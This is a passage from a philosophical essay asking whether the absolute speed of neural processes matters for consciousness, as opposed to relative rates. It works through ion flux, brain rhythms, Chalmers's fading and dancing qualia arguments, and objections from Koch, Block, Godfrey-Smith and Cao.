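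The difference arises because ions enter through a fibre's surface and mix with those already inside, and a thin fibre has much more surface relative to its volume. Changing the membrane voltage by a tenth of a volt takes about 6,000 ions per square micrometre of membrane. For an axon a tenth of a micrometre across, about as thin as axons get, this is about 2,000 ions per micrometre of length. At textbook concentrations, the same stretch already contains about 70,000 sodium ions, so one spike adds nearly 3 per cent. For a squid fibre half a millimetre across, the same calculation gives about one part in 600,000. These figures are minimums, because potassium is already leaving while sodium enters, so more sodium has to enter to compensate. The published numbers therefore look roughly right.

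That calculation doesn't include duration. If the size of the change is what matters, the proposal requires a ratio of amounts, not of speeds. The proposal also distinguishes between two accelerated brains with identical voltages. At 1,000 times normal speed, the high-conductance copy moves as much charge per spike as the original, so the contents of a thin fibre still change by 10 per cent. The low-capacitance copy moves a thousandth as much, so the change is only 0.01 per cent. Sacks and colleagues don't discuss sped-up cells, but on their view the high-conductance copy seems a much better candidate for experience.

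Taken literally, the "several milliseconds" is an absolute rate, though only a lower limit on speed, which a faster brain would easily meet. The limit matters to the argument because plants also produce spikes, as Sacks and colleagues acknowledge, and by textbook figures a plant's spike usually lasts a second or more. They distinguish animals by how rapidly one excitable cell recruits others to produce corrective behaviour. But a response to a torn membrane has to be quick relative to how fast the cell leaks. If both slowed down a thousandfold, the cell would be in no more danger than before. Their reason for caring about milliseconds therefore supports a relative rate, even though they state it as an absolute one.

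Koch agrees that nobody would be conscious without the inrush of ions, but he says the same of a beating heart, oxygenated blood and the right mix of chemicals in certain brain regions. He regards all of these as background conditions and gives three reasons for thinking that consciousness needs more.

During a major epileptic seizure, huge numbers of positive ions flow into cells across the cortex, and the patient quickly loses consciousness. Koch concludes that what matters is how the inflow is "patterned across time and neurons". This is awkward for Sacks and colleagues, who had said that the activity of excitable cells must be synchronised, because activity during a seizure is extremely synchronised. They need a particular kind of coordination but haven't specified which kind.

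The second reason concerns the cerebellum, which contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. These cells fire at high rates, yet according to Koch, losing the cerebellum has no measurable effect on whether someone is conscious or what they are conscious of. He says the same of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. So it must matter which neurons the ions flow into. Koch isn't discussing speed, but it also follows that a rapid inflow of ions at a high firing rate is not enough for experience.

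Koch's third case is imaginary. He says that if conditions at the birth of the universe had been slightly different, antimatter might have been more common than matter. Sodium, calcium and hydrogen ions would then carry negative charge, and neurons made of antimatter would work just as ours do. Positive charge therefore can't be what matters, and Koch thinks the overall causal effect of the inflow matters instead.

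The first two cases show only that the inrush isn't sufficient for experience, and Sacks and colleagues never claimed that it was. The antimatter case goes further, but they could answer it by dropping the word "positive", since an antimatter neuron still has ions rushing through its membrane. The case resembles rescaled physics, where one feature of every process changes at once and the relations between processes stay the same. Someone who agrees with Koch that the sign of the charge is irrelevant therefore has a similar reason to think that the absolute rate is irrelevant too. A fast brain in an ordinary room would differ noticeably from its neighbours, but so would an antimatter brain, which would annihilate on contact with ordinary matter.

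Koch also says that studying ion channels to understand consciousness is like studying the electrons in a transistor to understand the internet. The comparison assumes that consciousness belongs to whole systems and depends little on the nature of their parts, which Sacks and colleagues dispute.

In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) describe feelings as mental experiences of body states, and argue that they require the nervous system to map those states. They add that feelings probably also depend on factors such as how intense the bodily event is and how awake the person is. According to textbook physiology, much of the information about the body's interior travels along thin fibres that lack myelin, the fatty wrapping that speeds up conduction. These fibres carry spikes at around one metre per second, compared with up to 120 metres per second in the fastest axons. Because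 they are slow, someone who stubs a toe often feels a sharp pain first and a dull ache a second or so later.

People feel the ache even though it arrives late. Among fibres without myelin, thinner ones conduct more slowly and, by the calculation above, undergo a larger proportional change in ions. If Sacks and colleagues are right, the fibres that contribute most to feeling may therefore be among the slowest. The speed of ion channels could still matter, because a spike can travel slowly along a fibre whose channels open within a millisecond or so.

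### Electrical and chemical signals by turns

The philosopher Ned Block suggests that experience may depend on how the brain alternates between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. A signal that passes through ten neurons connected by chemical synapses changes form eighteen times.

Block develops the idea in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, for example, since both break when hit with a hammer, but glass breaks because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role. Block thinks it could instead depend on the realizer, which may include brain processes below the level of computation. He told the physicist Sean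 Carroll that he gives the two possibilities equal odds.

This distinction leaves room for speed to matter. If the role is a computation, it specifies the order of the steps, and how long each step takes is a fact about the realizer. Block doesn't draw this conclusion. When Carroll suggested that the cells in our bodies experience the passage of time and that this might have something to do with consciousness, Block agreed and called experience "intrinsically temporal". That implies that experiences take time, but not that they must take a particular amount of time.

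Block's own evidence comes from animal evolution. Comb jellies are transparent sea creatures that may have been the first to branch off from all other animals. At an early stage of life, the neurons in a comb jelly's nerve net are fused together, and biologists who examined them found no synapses. Block takes this to show what a purely electrical nervous system can do. He says comb jellies didn't give rise to more complex animals, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems did, and these include every animal that seems a plausible candidate for consciousness.

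The evidence is weak, as Block partly acknowledges. He told Carroll that biologists were still arguing about whether comb jellies came first, and that his proposal was "just a speculation". Some biologists think comb jellies communicate mainly by chemicals after all. Comb jellies are still alive, so they were a dead end only in the sense that nothing more complex descended from them. Even if the history is right, chemical synapses might have helped other animals by making learning easier, with consciousness playing no part.

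SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) sums up this kind of doubt, which the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau shares, as "Where's the mechanism?" Block considers inhibition, by which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but concedes that electrical synapses can inhibit too. Learning is a better candidate because in animals it relies on chemical synapses. But a machine that learned equally well in some other way would seem to have what matters, and Block would need to explain why it doesn't.

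Godfrey-Smith objects that alternating between electrical and chemical signals may be a nearly unavoidable piece of good design. A nervous system that broadcast many chemicals, without connections to particular cells, could manage simple tasks that didn't need much speed. A purely electrical one might be very fast but would have trouble rewiring itself through experience. Any animal that has to be both quick and able to learn will probably combine the two. That would explain why brains alternate between them, but not why doing so should feel like anything. Godfrey-Smith doesn't see how Block's proposal helps to close what philosophers call the explanatory gap, between a physical description and an understanding of why it comes with experience.

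I think this objection is right but limited. It would not trouble Block much, because he thinks that closing the gap will take a breakthrough and that nobody can predict what form the explanation will take.

The proposal requires a particular kind of process, in which electrical and chemical signals alternate. Block says he cares about mechanisms, not materials, and he allows that neurons might work with other ions. Other ions would generally diffuse and pass through channels at different speeds, so he seems to accept some variation in rates. A brain in rescaled physics would still have this alternation, only faster, but an electronic copy that used voltages throughout would lack it even at biological speed.

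In an older reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block does mention timing. He says that some of the ways neurons affect each other, such as the slow spread of transmitter through the fluid between cells, may be difficult or impossible to simulate "in real time in a small space". He then sets the problem aside for the sake of argument. The problem arises because the chips must keep up with the neurons that the surgeon hasn't yet replaced, and it would disappear if the whole brain could run at the speed of the slowest chip.

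### Rhythms in flies and people

Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is also electrical, but it involves large parts of the brain at once. Besides spikes and the transmitter they release, brains have slower, more diffuse patterns of activity. Ions move back and forth across the membranes of many cells in a coordinated way, often too weakly to trigger a spike. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the resulting rhythms. Spikes and rhythms affect each other, but Godfrey-Smith regards them as partly distinct. He conjectures that their combination is central to felt experience, and calls this view the neural dynamics of subjectivity.

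Brain rhythms change between sleep and waking, between relaxed and attentive states, and under anaesthesia. Godfrey-Smith admits that these differences don't prove much. Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products of brain activity, or that they only help to keep it under control. In the late twentieth century, Rodolfo Llinás, Wolf Singer and others argued that fast "gamma" rhythms bind an object's colour and shape into one visual experience, but this is still very controversial.

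He finds more persuasive evidence in flies, which have about 200,000 neurons. Van Swinderen and Greenspan (2003) moved a shape through a fly's field of view while recording from its brain. They found a response in the "beta" range, which they put at 20 to 30 hertz, and a slower one. Reward altered only the beta response. The beta response also depended on the object's shape but not on how the object and its background were lit, while the slower response depended on the lighting but not the shape. When the fly was in a sleep-like state, the beta response became much weaker but the slower one did not. These results are what one would expect if the beta rhythm were involved in paying attention to objects.

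Grabowska and colleagues (2020) showed flies two objects, each flickering at its own rate. When a fly attended to an object, that object's flicker rate appeared in its brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and at first their brain activity mostly matched the flicker of the larger one. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. When both objects were in view again, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller one.

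The tags were slower than beta rhythms, so the researchers could compare the two. They found that the fly's own beta rhythm locked on to the tag of the object the fly was attending to, meaning that the rhythm's peaks and troughs kept a constant timing relative to the flicker. After the reward made the smaller object more interesting, the rhythm locked on to that object's tag.

Attention isn't the same as experience, and nobody knows whether flies have experiences. Godfrey-Smith also points out that the researchers manipulated the reward circuit and saw the rhythm change, whereas it would be more convincing to manipulate the rhythm and see attention change. Researchers have done something closer to this in people. When they used an electrical device on the scalp to bring a slow rhythm into better synchrony, people did better on memory tasks. That suggests that some rhythms affect how the brain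 functions, although the evidence concerns memory and not experience.

The other part of Godfrey-Smith's case comes from what experience is like. At any moment a person may be attending to one thing while also having a mood, a level of energy, sounds in the background and a sense of how their body feels. He calls all of this together an experiential profile. Large-scale rhythms that many influences modify at once seem to him to have the right structure to explain it. This is more than Block offers for the alternation of signals. But the weather over an ocean also has a large-scale state that many influences modify at once, so the rhythms' resemblance to experience does not yet explain it.

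Block suggested an objection to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and other modern devices constantly expose people to flicker, which might disturb their brain rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much to consciousness, why don't we notice obvious effects? Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

Flickering light provides a partial answer. Lamps that run directly on mains electricity flicker 100 or 120 times a second, which is several times faster than beta rhythms and too fast for most people to see. At slower rates the effects are obvious. Many people see colours and moving patterns when they close their eyes in front of a strobe light flashing about ten times a second, and flashing lights can trigger seizures in a small minority. But the strobe also makes many neurons in the visual system fire in the ordinary way, so these effects don't show that the rhythms are responsible.

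In 2026 Godfrey-Smith set out what hardware would need if this view is right. The rhythms would have to be physically present in the machine, so a program that only calculated what they would do wouldn't be enough. The sizes and shapes of the machine's parts would have to affect how it sustained its rhythms, and each node in its network would need something resembling a cell membrane. His view requires a kind of process that stands in the right relations to the network of spikes, but he doesn't give a frequency for the rhythms or say that the process needs an absolute rate.

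### A brain without separate levels

Biological computationalism, which Milinkovic and Aru present in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, covers membranes, chemical signals and rhythms. They accept that brains compute but think the standard theory of computation doesn't describe what brains do. In an ordinary computer, the instruction set, a fixed list of basic commands, separates programs from circuits. A program can run on any chip that follows the commands, and nothing else about the chip affects the result. Milinkovic and Aru hold that the brain has no such separation, and they set three conditions that an artificial system would have to meet to be conscious.

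The system must combine continuous and discrete processes. A neuron's voltage varies smoothly until it passes the threshold, and then the neuron fires. Some neurons never fire, and instead combine spikes from many others into a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than spikes while using less energy. The combined activity of neurons also creates weak electric fields that make nearby cells slightly more or less likely to fire.

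The system's levels must also be inseparable, so that no scale, from molecules to the whole brain, has a computation of its own that the others merely support. Milinkovic and Aru think brains became this way because energy is scarce. Separate levels would each need their own machinery, and using the same processes at several scales takes less energy. Finally, the system's activity and its structure must shape each other. For example, some neurons could fire faster if they added more sodium channels, but they adjust their potassium channels instead because each spike then uses less energy.

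In a talk about the paper, Milinkovic says that the limits on energy are "not simply a matter of speed". In his view, they help to determine what the brain computes, so a brain with more energy would not just run the same computation faster. A high-conductance copy of the brain would use a thousand times as much power, but it could still meet all three conditions because it would already have the organisation that scarcity produced in the original. This assumes that a conscious system can be descended from or modelled on one that was short of energy, without being short of energy now.

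Milinkovic also says that in living systems "computational time is physical time", whereas digital computers only approximate this. A neuron's membrane provides a simple example. Suppose that one input raises the voltage and a second arrives after a delay $\Delta t$. By then, the fraction of the first that remains is

$$e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the membrane's time constant. With $\tau$ at ten milliseconds, 61 per cent remains after five milliseconds, so the two inputs together may be enough to make the cell fire. After 50 milliseconds less than 1 per cent remains, and they almost certainly act separately. The neuron doesn't need a clock or a stored number to tell these cases apart, because the passing of time does the work.

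This is a real difference from a computer that calculates the same decay step by step, which could take an hour to do so. But only the ratio $\Delta t/\tau$ appears in the formula. If the delay and the time constant both become a thousand times shorter, the same fraction remains and the cell makes the same distinction, so a computation can use physical time without requiring any particular number of seconds.

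Milinkovic's evidence that inseparable levels are related to consciousness comes from recordings of brain activity. He and his colleagues used a measure that the mathematician Lionel Barnett developed with Seth to estimate how strongly the brain's large-scale activity depends on what its smaller parts are doing. The dependence was stronger in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine, it sometimes stayed the same or increased. It was high in the drowsy first stage of sleep and lower in deep sleep.

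Most of this fits, including the ketamine result, since people given ketamine often report dreamlike experiences. REM sleep is harder to explain, because Milinkovic reports that the dependence is lower there too, yet people woken from it usually describe vivid dreams. Either dreaming needs less integration between scales than waking experience does, or the measure reflects something other than consciousness.

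The measure also can't detect absolute speed. Researchers record a signal by taking readings at regular intervals. If a brain ran a thousand times faster and they took readings a thousand times as often, they would get the same list of numbers, and anything they calculated from that list alone would be the same. Only the frequency labels would change, with 10-hertz activity now labeled 10,000 hertz.

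*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* raises a more basic objection. Brains with mixed processes and inseparable levels seem well suited to produce the features of experience that Milinkovic and Aru point to, such as its unity, coherence over time and sensitivity to context, but it doesn't follow that experience consists in having such processes. They could be just the way biology happens to produce those features. Milinkovic partly accepts this, saying that the three conditions are at best necessary and that a system might meet all of them without being conscious.

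They don't require living tissue either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that other materials could qualify if they computed in the same style. Research in Estonia (2026) words the energy condition as "metabolically (or more generally energetically) grounded". Every physical computer runs on energy, so this broader wording excludes nothing unless it means that energy must constrain how the system is organised, as it does in the brain. Milinkovic mentions hardware based on neurons, fluids or fields as possible ways to build such a system, but leaves open whether any of them would work.

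Their proposal therefore combines a kind of process with a set of relations between processes. It requires the relations to hold closely, since a small mismatch at one scale could spread to all the others, but it does not require the whole to run at any particular speed.

### Does the number of hertz matter?

Beta rhythms seem to go with attention in flies, and they are also important in humans, whose brains have over 400,000 times as many neurons. Flies and humans inherited similar ion channels and membranes from common ancestors, and these help determine how fast neural circuits oscillate, so we should expect the two species to have rhythms of similar frequency whether or not 20 to 30 hertz has some special connection with the mind. It would be more informative to find an animal whose neurons worked at a very different pace and see whether its attention still went with a rhythm at 20 to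 30 hertz, or with one that was faster or slower to match its neurons.

The best evidence for the rhythms also concerns a relation. A brain rhythm with phase $\theta_b$ (how far it has got through its cycles) locks on to a flicker with phase $\theta_s$ when, for some whole numbers $m$ and $n$,

$$m\,\theta_b(t) - n\,\theta_s(t) \approx \text{constant}$$

For example, suppose a 24-hertz rhythm locks on to a light that flickers six times a second. The light flashes once every four cycles, so $m = 1$ and $n = 4$. If both speed up a thousandfold, to 24,000 and 6,000 hertz, the ratio stays the same. If only the rhythm speeds up, 4,000 cycles pass between flashes. The rhythm would then have to be very steady, because a drift in its frequency of one part in 4,000 would put it a whole cycle off by the next flash.

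Similar problems arise inside the brain if the speed-up isn't uniform. A signal that travels ten centimetres at ten metres per second takes ten milliseconds, which is a quarter of a cycle at 25 hertz. In the high-conductance copy, a cycle lasts a thousandth as long, but spikes travel only about 32 times faster unless the fluid inside the fibres also conducts better. The same trip then takes about eight cycles, so regions that had coordinated their activity within a single cycle would be responding to what the others were doing about eight cycles earlier.

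The electric fields between cells would also change in the high-conductance copy, because its currents are a thousand times larger and the voltage a current sets up in the surrounding fluid is proportional to the current. If the fluid outside the cells stayed the same, a stray voltage of a tenth of a millivolt would become a tenth of a volt, as large as a spike. Effects from neighbouring cells that used to modify a cell's signals slightly would overwhelm them. In the low-capacitance copy, the membrane currents are no larger than before, so these fields keep their normal strength. Godfrey-Smith and Milinkovic and Aru would all have reason to doubt that a brain with such disordered rhythms and fields had normal experiences, and their reasons would not depend on the frequency of the rhythms.

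In rescaled physics, the brain's fluids, fibres and fields all stay in proportion, and so do its rhythms. If the brain were sped up in this way but the room around it were not, its rhythms could no longer lock on to a flickering object as the flies' did. This would matter to Godfrey-Smith, whose account of experience also requires sensing and action. But if the object flickered a thousand times faster, the brain could follow it again at its own unchanged speed.

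## Does speed belong to the organisation that makes a mind?

Microsoft Word runs faster on some computers than on others, but it is the same program on all of them. Godfrey-Smith uses this example to describe how functionalists have traditionally treated time. As long as a system gets through the right steps, it doesn't matter how long they take. Seth says in his Noema essay that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the algorithm would still be the same. If having a mind were just running the right program in this sense, speed could make no difference to experience.

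Seth takes this as a reason to doubt that minds are programs, because living systems exist in continuous time and experience seems to flow. But a process can depend on physical time without having to run at a particular speed. One of his own examples, which comes from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder, is the governor of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, which partly closes a valve and lets in less steam. The balls settle at a distance below the pivot of

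$$h = \frac{g}{\omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\omega$ is how fast the spindle turns. At 60 turns a minute, $h$ is about 25 centimetres, and at 120 turns it is about 6. The governor doesn't calculate anything, and it works only because its parts move in real time. Yet an engine meant to run twice as fast can also have a governor, as long as someone builds it to suit that engine.

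Time seems to matter in at least one way. Campero and colleagues imagine someone writing out an algorithm on a wall, with its states laid out in space. The wall preserves the order of the steps as well as a running computer does, but the two seem importantly different. A functionalist can explain the difference by requiring each state to bring about the next one. That takes time, but the requirement doesn't specify how much.

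### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being has the same kind of experiences. To specify a functional organisation, one lists a system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on external inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave. Chalmers allows that we can conceive of a copy of a brain that has no experience, but he argues that the laws of nature almost certainly rule it out.

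Chalmers first supposes that he is wrong, and that a silicon system called Robot has exactly the organisation of his own brain but feels nothing. A series of systems connects him to Robot, each with slightly more silicon than the last. Every chip turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the neuron it replaces. All these systems are watching a basketball game and behave in the same way.

If Robot isn't conscious, experience has to disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron ends a rich experience of the game, which Chalmers thinks would be unlike any law of nature we know. If it fades instead, a system in the middle of the series, whom he calls Joe, might see faint pink where Chalmers sees bright red. But Joe would still say and judge that the players' shirts are bright red, because his brain has the same organisation as Chalmers's. He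 would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Some blind patients do insist that they can see, but their ability to form beliefs is damaged, and Joe's isn't. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely doesn't fade, in which case Robot is conscious.

Searle described a patient whose neurons are being replaced by chips, and who knows he is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers answers that no part of the system could hold this knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and it would be strange if the chips produced the patient's horror.

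This leaves open whether Robot's experiences are like ours, since Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. In that case, suppose that the replacement happens in ten equal stages. At least one stage must change the experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes couldn't turn red into blue. Chalmers imagines building the silicon circuit for that tenth of the brain, installing it next to the original and adding a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, an apple on his desk changes colour before his eyes, and he can't notice, because noticing would require his brain to do something different. He finds such "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than fading ones. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.)

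Block objects that this begs the question. If experience depends on what a brain is made of, it does change when the switch flips, and the person fails to notice. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change, and cites research on people who miss large changes in what they are looking at. But in the usual demonstrations people are attending to something else, whereas Chalmers's subject is staring at the apple.

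### A circuit that runs too fast

By Chalmers's list of components, states and rules, a copy that runs 1,000 times faster has the same organisation as the original, because the rules mention only previous states. But the description also has to determine behaviour, which takes time. In an ordinary body, the fast brain would send the commands for a half-second word in half a millisecond, too fast for the muscles to follow. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, explains that two systems with the same organisation must be in "corresponding states at corresponding times". If that means the same times by the clock, the fast brain isn't a copy in the required sense, and Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences doesn't apply to it. If the fast brain's state after one second can correspond to the original's state after 1,000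 seconds, the principle applies and the fast brain has the same experiences.

Some of Chalmers's own examples involve enormous changes of speed, though he doesn't say so. He extends the fading argument to a system in which one tiny person does the work of every neuron by keeping written records of their states. If this person updated one record a second, updating all $10^{11}$ neurons in Chalmers's example once would take about 3,200 years. If each round of updates covered a millisecond of brain activity, a second of experience would take 3.2 million years. To keep up with an ordinary body, the person would have to update $10^{14}$ records a second. Unless the person works that fast, Chalmers's argument requires that speed not matter.

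Chalmers discusses speed in his dancing qualia argument. He says that if a copy is much faster than the original, one can't put a circuit from one into the other and expect it to work, but one can change the speed of either system to match the other and then do the experiment. One would slow a fast silicon copy to biological speed, install the switch between the two circuits and conclude that the slowed copy has normal experiences. The experiment would leave untested only whether the change of speed itself altered those experiences. Chalmers thinks it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do this when nothing else could.

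That is a judgement about plausibility, and speed does sometimes change the character of a process. Water in a narrow pipe flows smoothly when it moves slowly and becomes turbulent when it moves fast. In a pipe two centimetres wide, this happens at roughly 12 centimetres a second. Physicists predict it from the Reynolds number,

$$Re = \frac{vL}{\nu}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the flow, $L$ the width of the pipe and $\nu$ the kinematic viscosity. Turbulence usually begins somewhat above 2,000. Someone who thinks experience has a speed limit could use this to show that such limits needn't be arbitrary. But the Reynolds number is a ratio. In rescaled physics, viscosity and speed rise by the same factor, so smooth flow stays smooth. The example therefore supports a limit on relative rates, and an absolute limit would need a different kind of explanation.

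The fading argument can also be adapted to speed, although Chalmers doesn't do this. The adapted version uses a series of brains in rescaled physics, each 1 per cent faster than the one before and in a room that has sped up with it. It takes about 700 steps to reach 1,000 times normal speed. The brains' owners all watch the same game, each at their own pace, and say the same things about it. If the final brain has no experience, then either experience vanishes at a single 1 per cent step or someone in the middle, at perhaps 30 times normal speed, sees pink and sincerely reports bright red. Anyone who finds Joe implausible should find this person implausible too.

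Mogensen's reply to the original argument relies on vagueness. Suppose that a vivid experience of the game just is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether the thing that has it still counts as a brain. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a fainter one, so he isn't mistaking a faded experience for a vivid one.

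Someone who thinks experience requires an absolute rate could use this to argue that the pattern has a tempo, so it is unclear whether the same pattern exists at 30 times normal speed. But they would first have to explain why tempo is part of the pattern. Naming brain rhythms by their frequency, as neuroscientists do, is a way of sorting recordings and doesn't settle what experience depends on.

### What a buffer would do

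Chalmers's remark that a fast circuit can't simply be switched in is true of a direct connection. Many neurons add together inputs that arrive several milliseconds apart. In a circuit running 1,000 times too fast, the effect of the first input would be gone within about 50 microseconds, long before the second arrived. An engineer could get round this with a buffer, which would:

1. store half a millisecond of incoming signals;
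2. play them to the circuit in half a microsecond;
3. freeze the circuit until the next batch;
4. release the circuit's outputs at the normal pace over the next half-millisecond.

The outputs would be half a millisecond late, but signals usually take about a millisecond to pass from one neuron to another, so faster connections at the edges of the circuit could make up for the delay. The rest of the brain would then receive the usual signals at the usual times.

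Chalmers's dancing qualia argument then applies to the fast circuit, which works in bursts at 1,000 times biological speed and stands still 99.9 per cent of the time. If he is right that flipping the switch between the circuits can't change someone's experience without their noticing, this difference in timing doesn't affect the experience. Individual processes could run at any speed, and his argument would leave only the circuit's average pace untested.

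A critic could say that part of the person's experience now switches off between bursts, 2,000 times a second, and the dancing argument can't rule that out. Mogensen notes that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them, and that we should expect not to notice such gaps because nobody is there to register them. But an unnoticed gap would not show that the frames on either side had changed.

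A buffer could also connect an entire fast brain to an ordinary body. The person would seem normal from the outside, but each half-second of thought would consist of a thousand short bursts with a total running time of half a millisecond. Someone who holds that experience needs an absolute rate would have to decide whether that rate applies within a burst or across the whole half-second. If it applies within a burst, a person who behaves normally in every way might feel nothing, a result Chalmers finds very hard to accept.

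### When is a copy close enough?

Godfrey-Smith rejects an assumption behind both replacement arguments, that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. He thinks systems made of different materials can be functionally similar to some degree, but never perfect functional duplicates. His simplest example is timing. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or two processes are slightly less well synchronised, the copy is doing something different. Such differences may be tiny, but they accumulate in the brain and in the person's behaviour as chips replace more neurons. Experience could then change too, "first a little, then a lot", without anyone having to be mistaken about their experience while everything else stayed the same.

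Whether two systems count as doing the same thing can depend on how finely they are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in its entry on multiple realizability, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. In 2012 the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects do the same thing in different ways. They said that the eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but do different things when described finely, because they respond to different ranges of light. In 2016, under revised criteria, Shapiro and Polger counted the same eyes as a genuine case of multiple realization.

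Chalmers considered imperfect copies in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, and he raised the point again when Godfrey-Smith gave his talk. Biological systems are noisy, so a neuron given the same input twice won't respond in exactly the same way. A chip only has to give a response that the neuron could have given. If the neuron's timing varies by a millisecond, a chip that is a fifth of a millisecond late is still within that variation.

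Godfrey-Smith replies that this looks at only one operation. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that each neuron in a chain varies at random by about $\sigma$, while each chip is late by a fixed amount $\delta$. After $n$ steps, the random variation has grown to about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because early and late responses partly cancel out. The delays don't cancel, so they add up to $n\delta$. The total delay exceeds the random variation when

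$$n > \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 millisecond and $\delta$ is 0.2 milliseconds, this happens after 25 steps. After 100 steps, the copy is 20 milliseconds late, while the original would typically have varied by only 10. Godfrey-Smith adds that neurons change through use, so a chip that follows fixed rules will drift further from the neuron it replaced.

The calculation also shows how Chalmers could answer. If the chips were early as often as they were late and changed with use as neurons do, the copy would differ from the original only as much as the original itself might have varied. Such chips would be very hard to build, but it isn't clear why the copy would lack anything that mattered.

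Neither side's argument was about uniform speed-ups. One copy of a brain might run at normal speed but with half its connections delivering their signals five milliseconds late, while another runs 1,000 times too fast with all its timing in proportion. Measured in milliseconds, the delayed copy is much closer to the original. But its delays are a fifth of a cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm, enough to disrupt synchronised firing, while events that coincided in the original still coincide in the fast copy. Godfrey-Smith's claim that similarity comes in degrees leaves open whether to measure it in seconds or in proportions.

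Godfrey-Smith treats both synchrony and the total duration of brain processes as functionally relevant, and he says that if a process underlying experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience differs too. By the same reasoning, an experience that lasts five seconds in the original would last five milliseconds in the fast copy. But a shorter experience is still an experience, and the copy would remember it as having lasted as long as the original's did. Godfrey-Smith's argument removes a reason for thinking that biological details can't matter, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show that they do.

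### Functions that are hard to separate

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that few materials could do what a brain does, because evolution has closely linked the brain's metabolism with its information processing. ATP, for example, is a signal between cells as well as a source of energy. By textbook accounts, its breakdown product adenosine makes neurons less active and contributes to sleepiness. Even a chip with its own power supply would therefore have to send and detect these substances, as well as spikes and nitric oxide. Cao also counts changes inside a cell as part of its output, since they affect how the cell responds later.

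She mentions speed as one of the constraints and says it matters because behaviour is partly defined by its timing, and because many mental states can do their job only if they respond quickly enough and are properly coordinated with other processes or the environment. She refers here to Dennett's "Fast Thinking", and her reasons, like his, concern speed relative to something else.

Cao also points out that computers need enormous resources to simulate even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. If a computer simulated ten microseconds of it a day, a full millisecond would take 100 days, nearly nine billion times longer than in reality. She suspects that differences of this size could make some simulations physically impossible in the time and space available. Block, who had a similar worry about slowly spreading transmitter, added that some neurons exchange many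 kinds of molecule through direct connections.

These obstacles matter less for a complete copy, which has no living neurons to keep pace with. A simulation that needed 300 years for every second of brain activity would fail as a replacement part, but its slowness alone wouldn't show that it had no experience. A copy that runs faster than the brain doesn't have the problem of keeping up. It would fail Cao's test if it left out adenosine or got the proportions wrong, but so would a copy running at normal speed.

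Cao says her argument about replacement is compatible with Chalmers's principle that anything with the brain's functional organisation has the same experiences, but she doubts that many things could have that organisation. Chalmers accepts that the principle doesn't apply to silicon if silicon can't do what neurons do. Seth sees this as a weakness, because we can't learn much about the actual world by imagining things that its laws forbid. That is a fair objection to using replacement stories as evidence, and it applies equally to using a brain in rescaled physics as evidence that fast brains are conscious. Imagining such a brain can still help us work out what a theory implies, since the result depends on whether the theory ties experience to an absolute rate or to relative rates.

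### Timing and digital machines

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers into three degrees of strength. A degree 1 objection counts against the view that computation alone determines consciousness, but leaves digital consciousness possible. Degree 2 means digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 means it is impossible. They assign degree 1 to the objection that physical time matters. In real-time computing, correct timing is part of the task, so a theory of mind could include timing and remain broadly computational. They assign degree 3 to the objection that consciousness needs analog processing, because a digital machine can at best approximate continuous quantities.

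The low rating for timing is reasonable, whether the requirement concerns relative or absolute rates. Engineers can set the speed of a digital machine, so if experience needed a particular pace, they could in principle slow a fast machine to match. If the required timing were very fine and involved every neuron in a brain, degree 2 would be more accurate, because perhaps no digital machine could coordinate it all.

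A biological naturalist may object that computers only follow a sequence of steps, while brains have continuous dynamics. This objection would exclude a digital copy of a brain that ran at biological speed, but not an analog copy that ran 1,000 times faster. So it gives no reason to think that the speed of those dynamics matters.

### Do fast machines need consciousness?

Another argument connects speed with consciousness through what consciousness is for. Farisco and colleagues note that the brain receives many kinds of information, can't process complex combinations of them in parallel, and has to act in time. It copes by combining the results of separate processes and broadcasting them widely through a sudden, organised burst of activity that they call "ignition". They consider this integration one of the defining features of conscious processing. A machine that handles far more data far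 more quickly might do the same tasks without this integration. They note that one can interpret this as an argument against artificial consciousness, and cite the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz.

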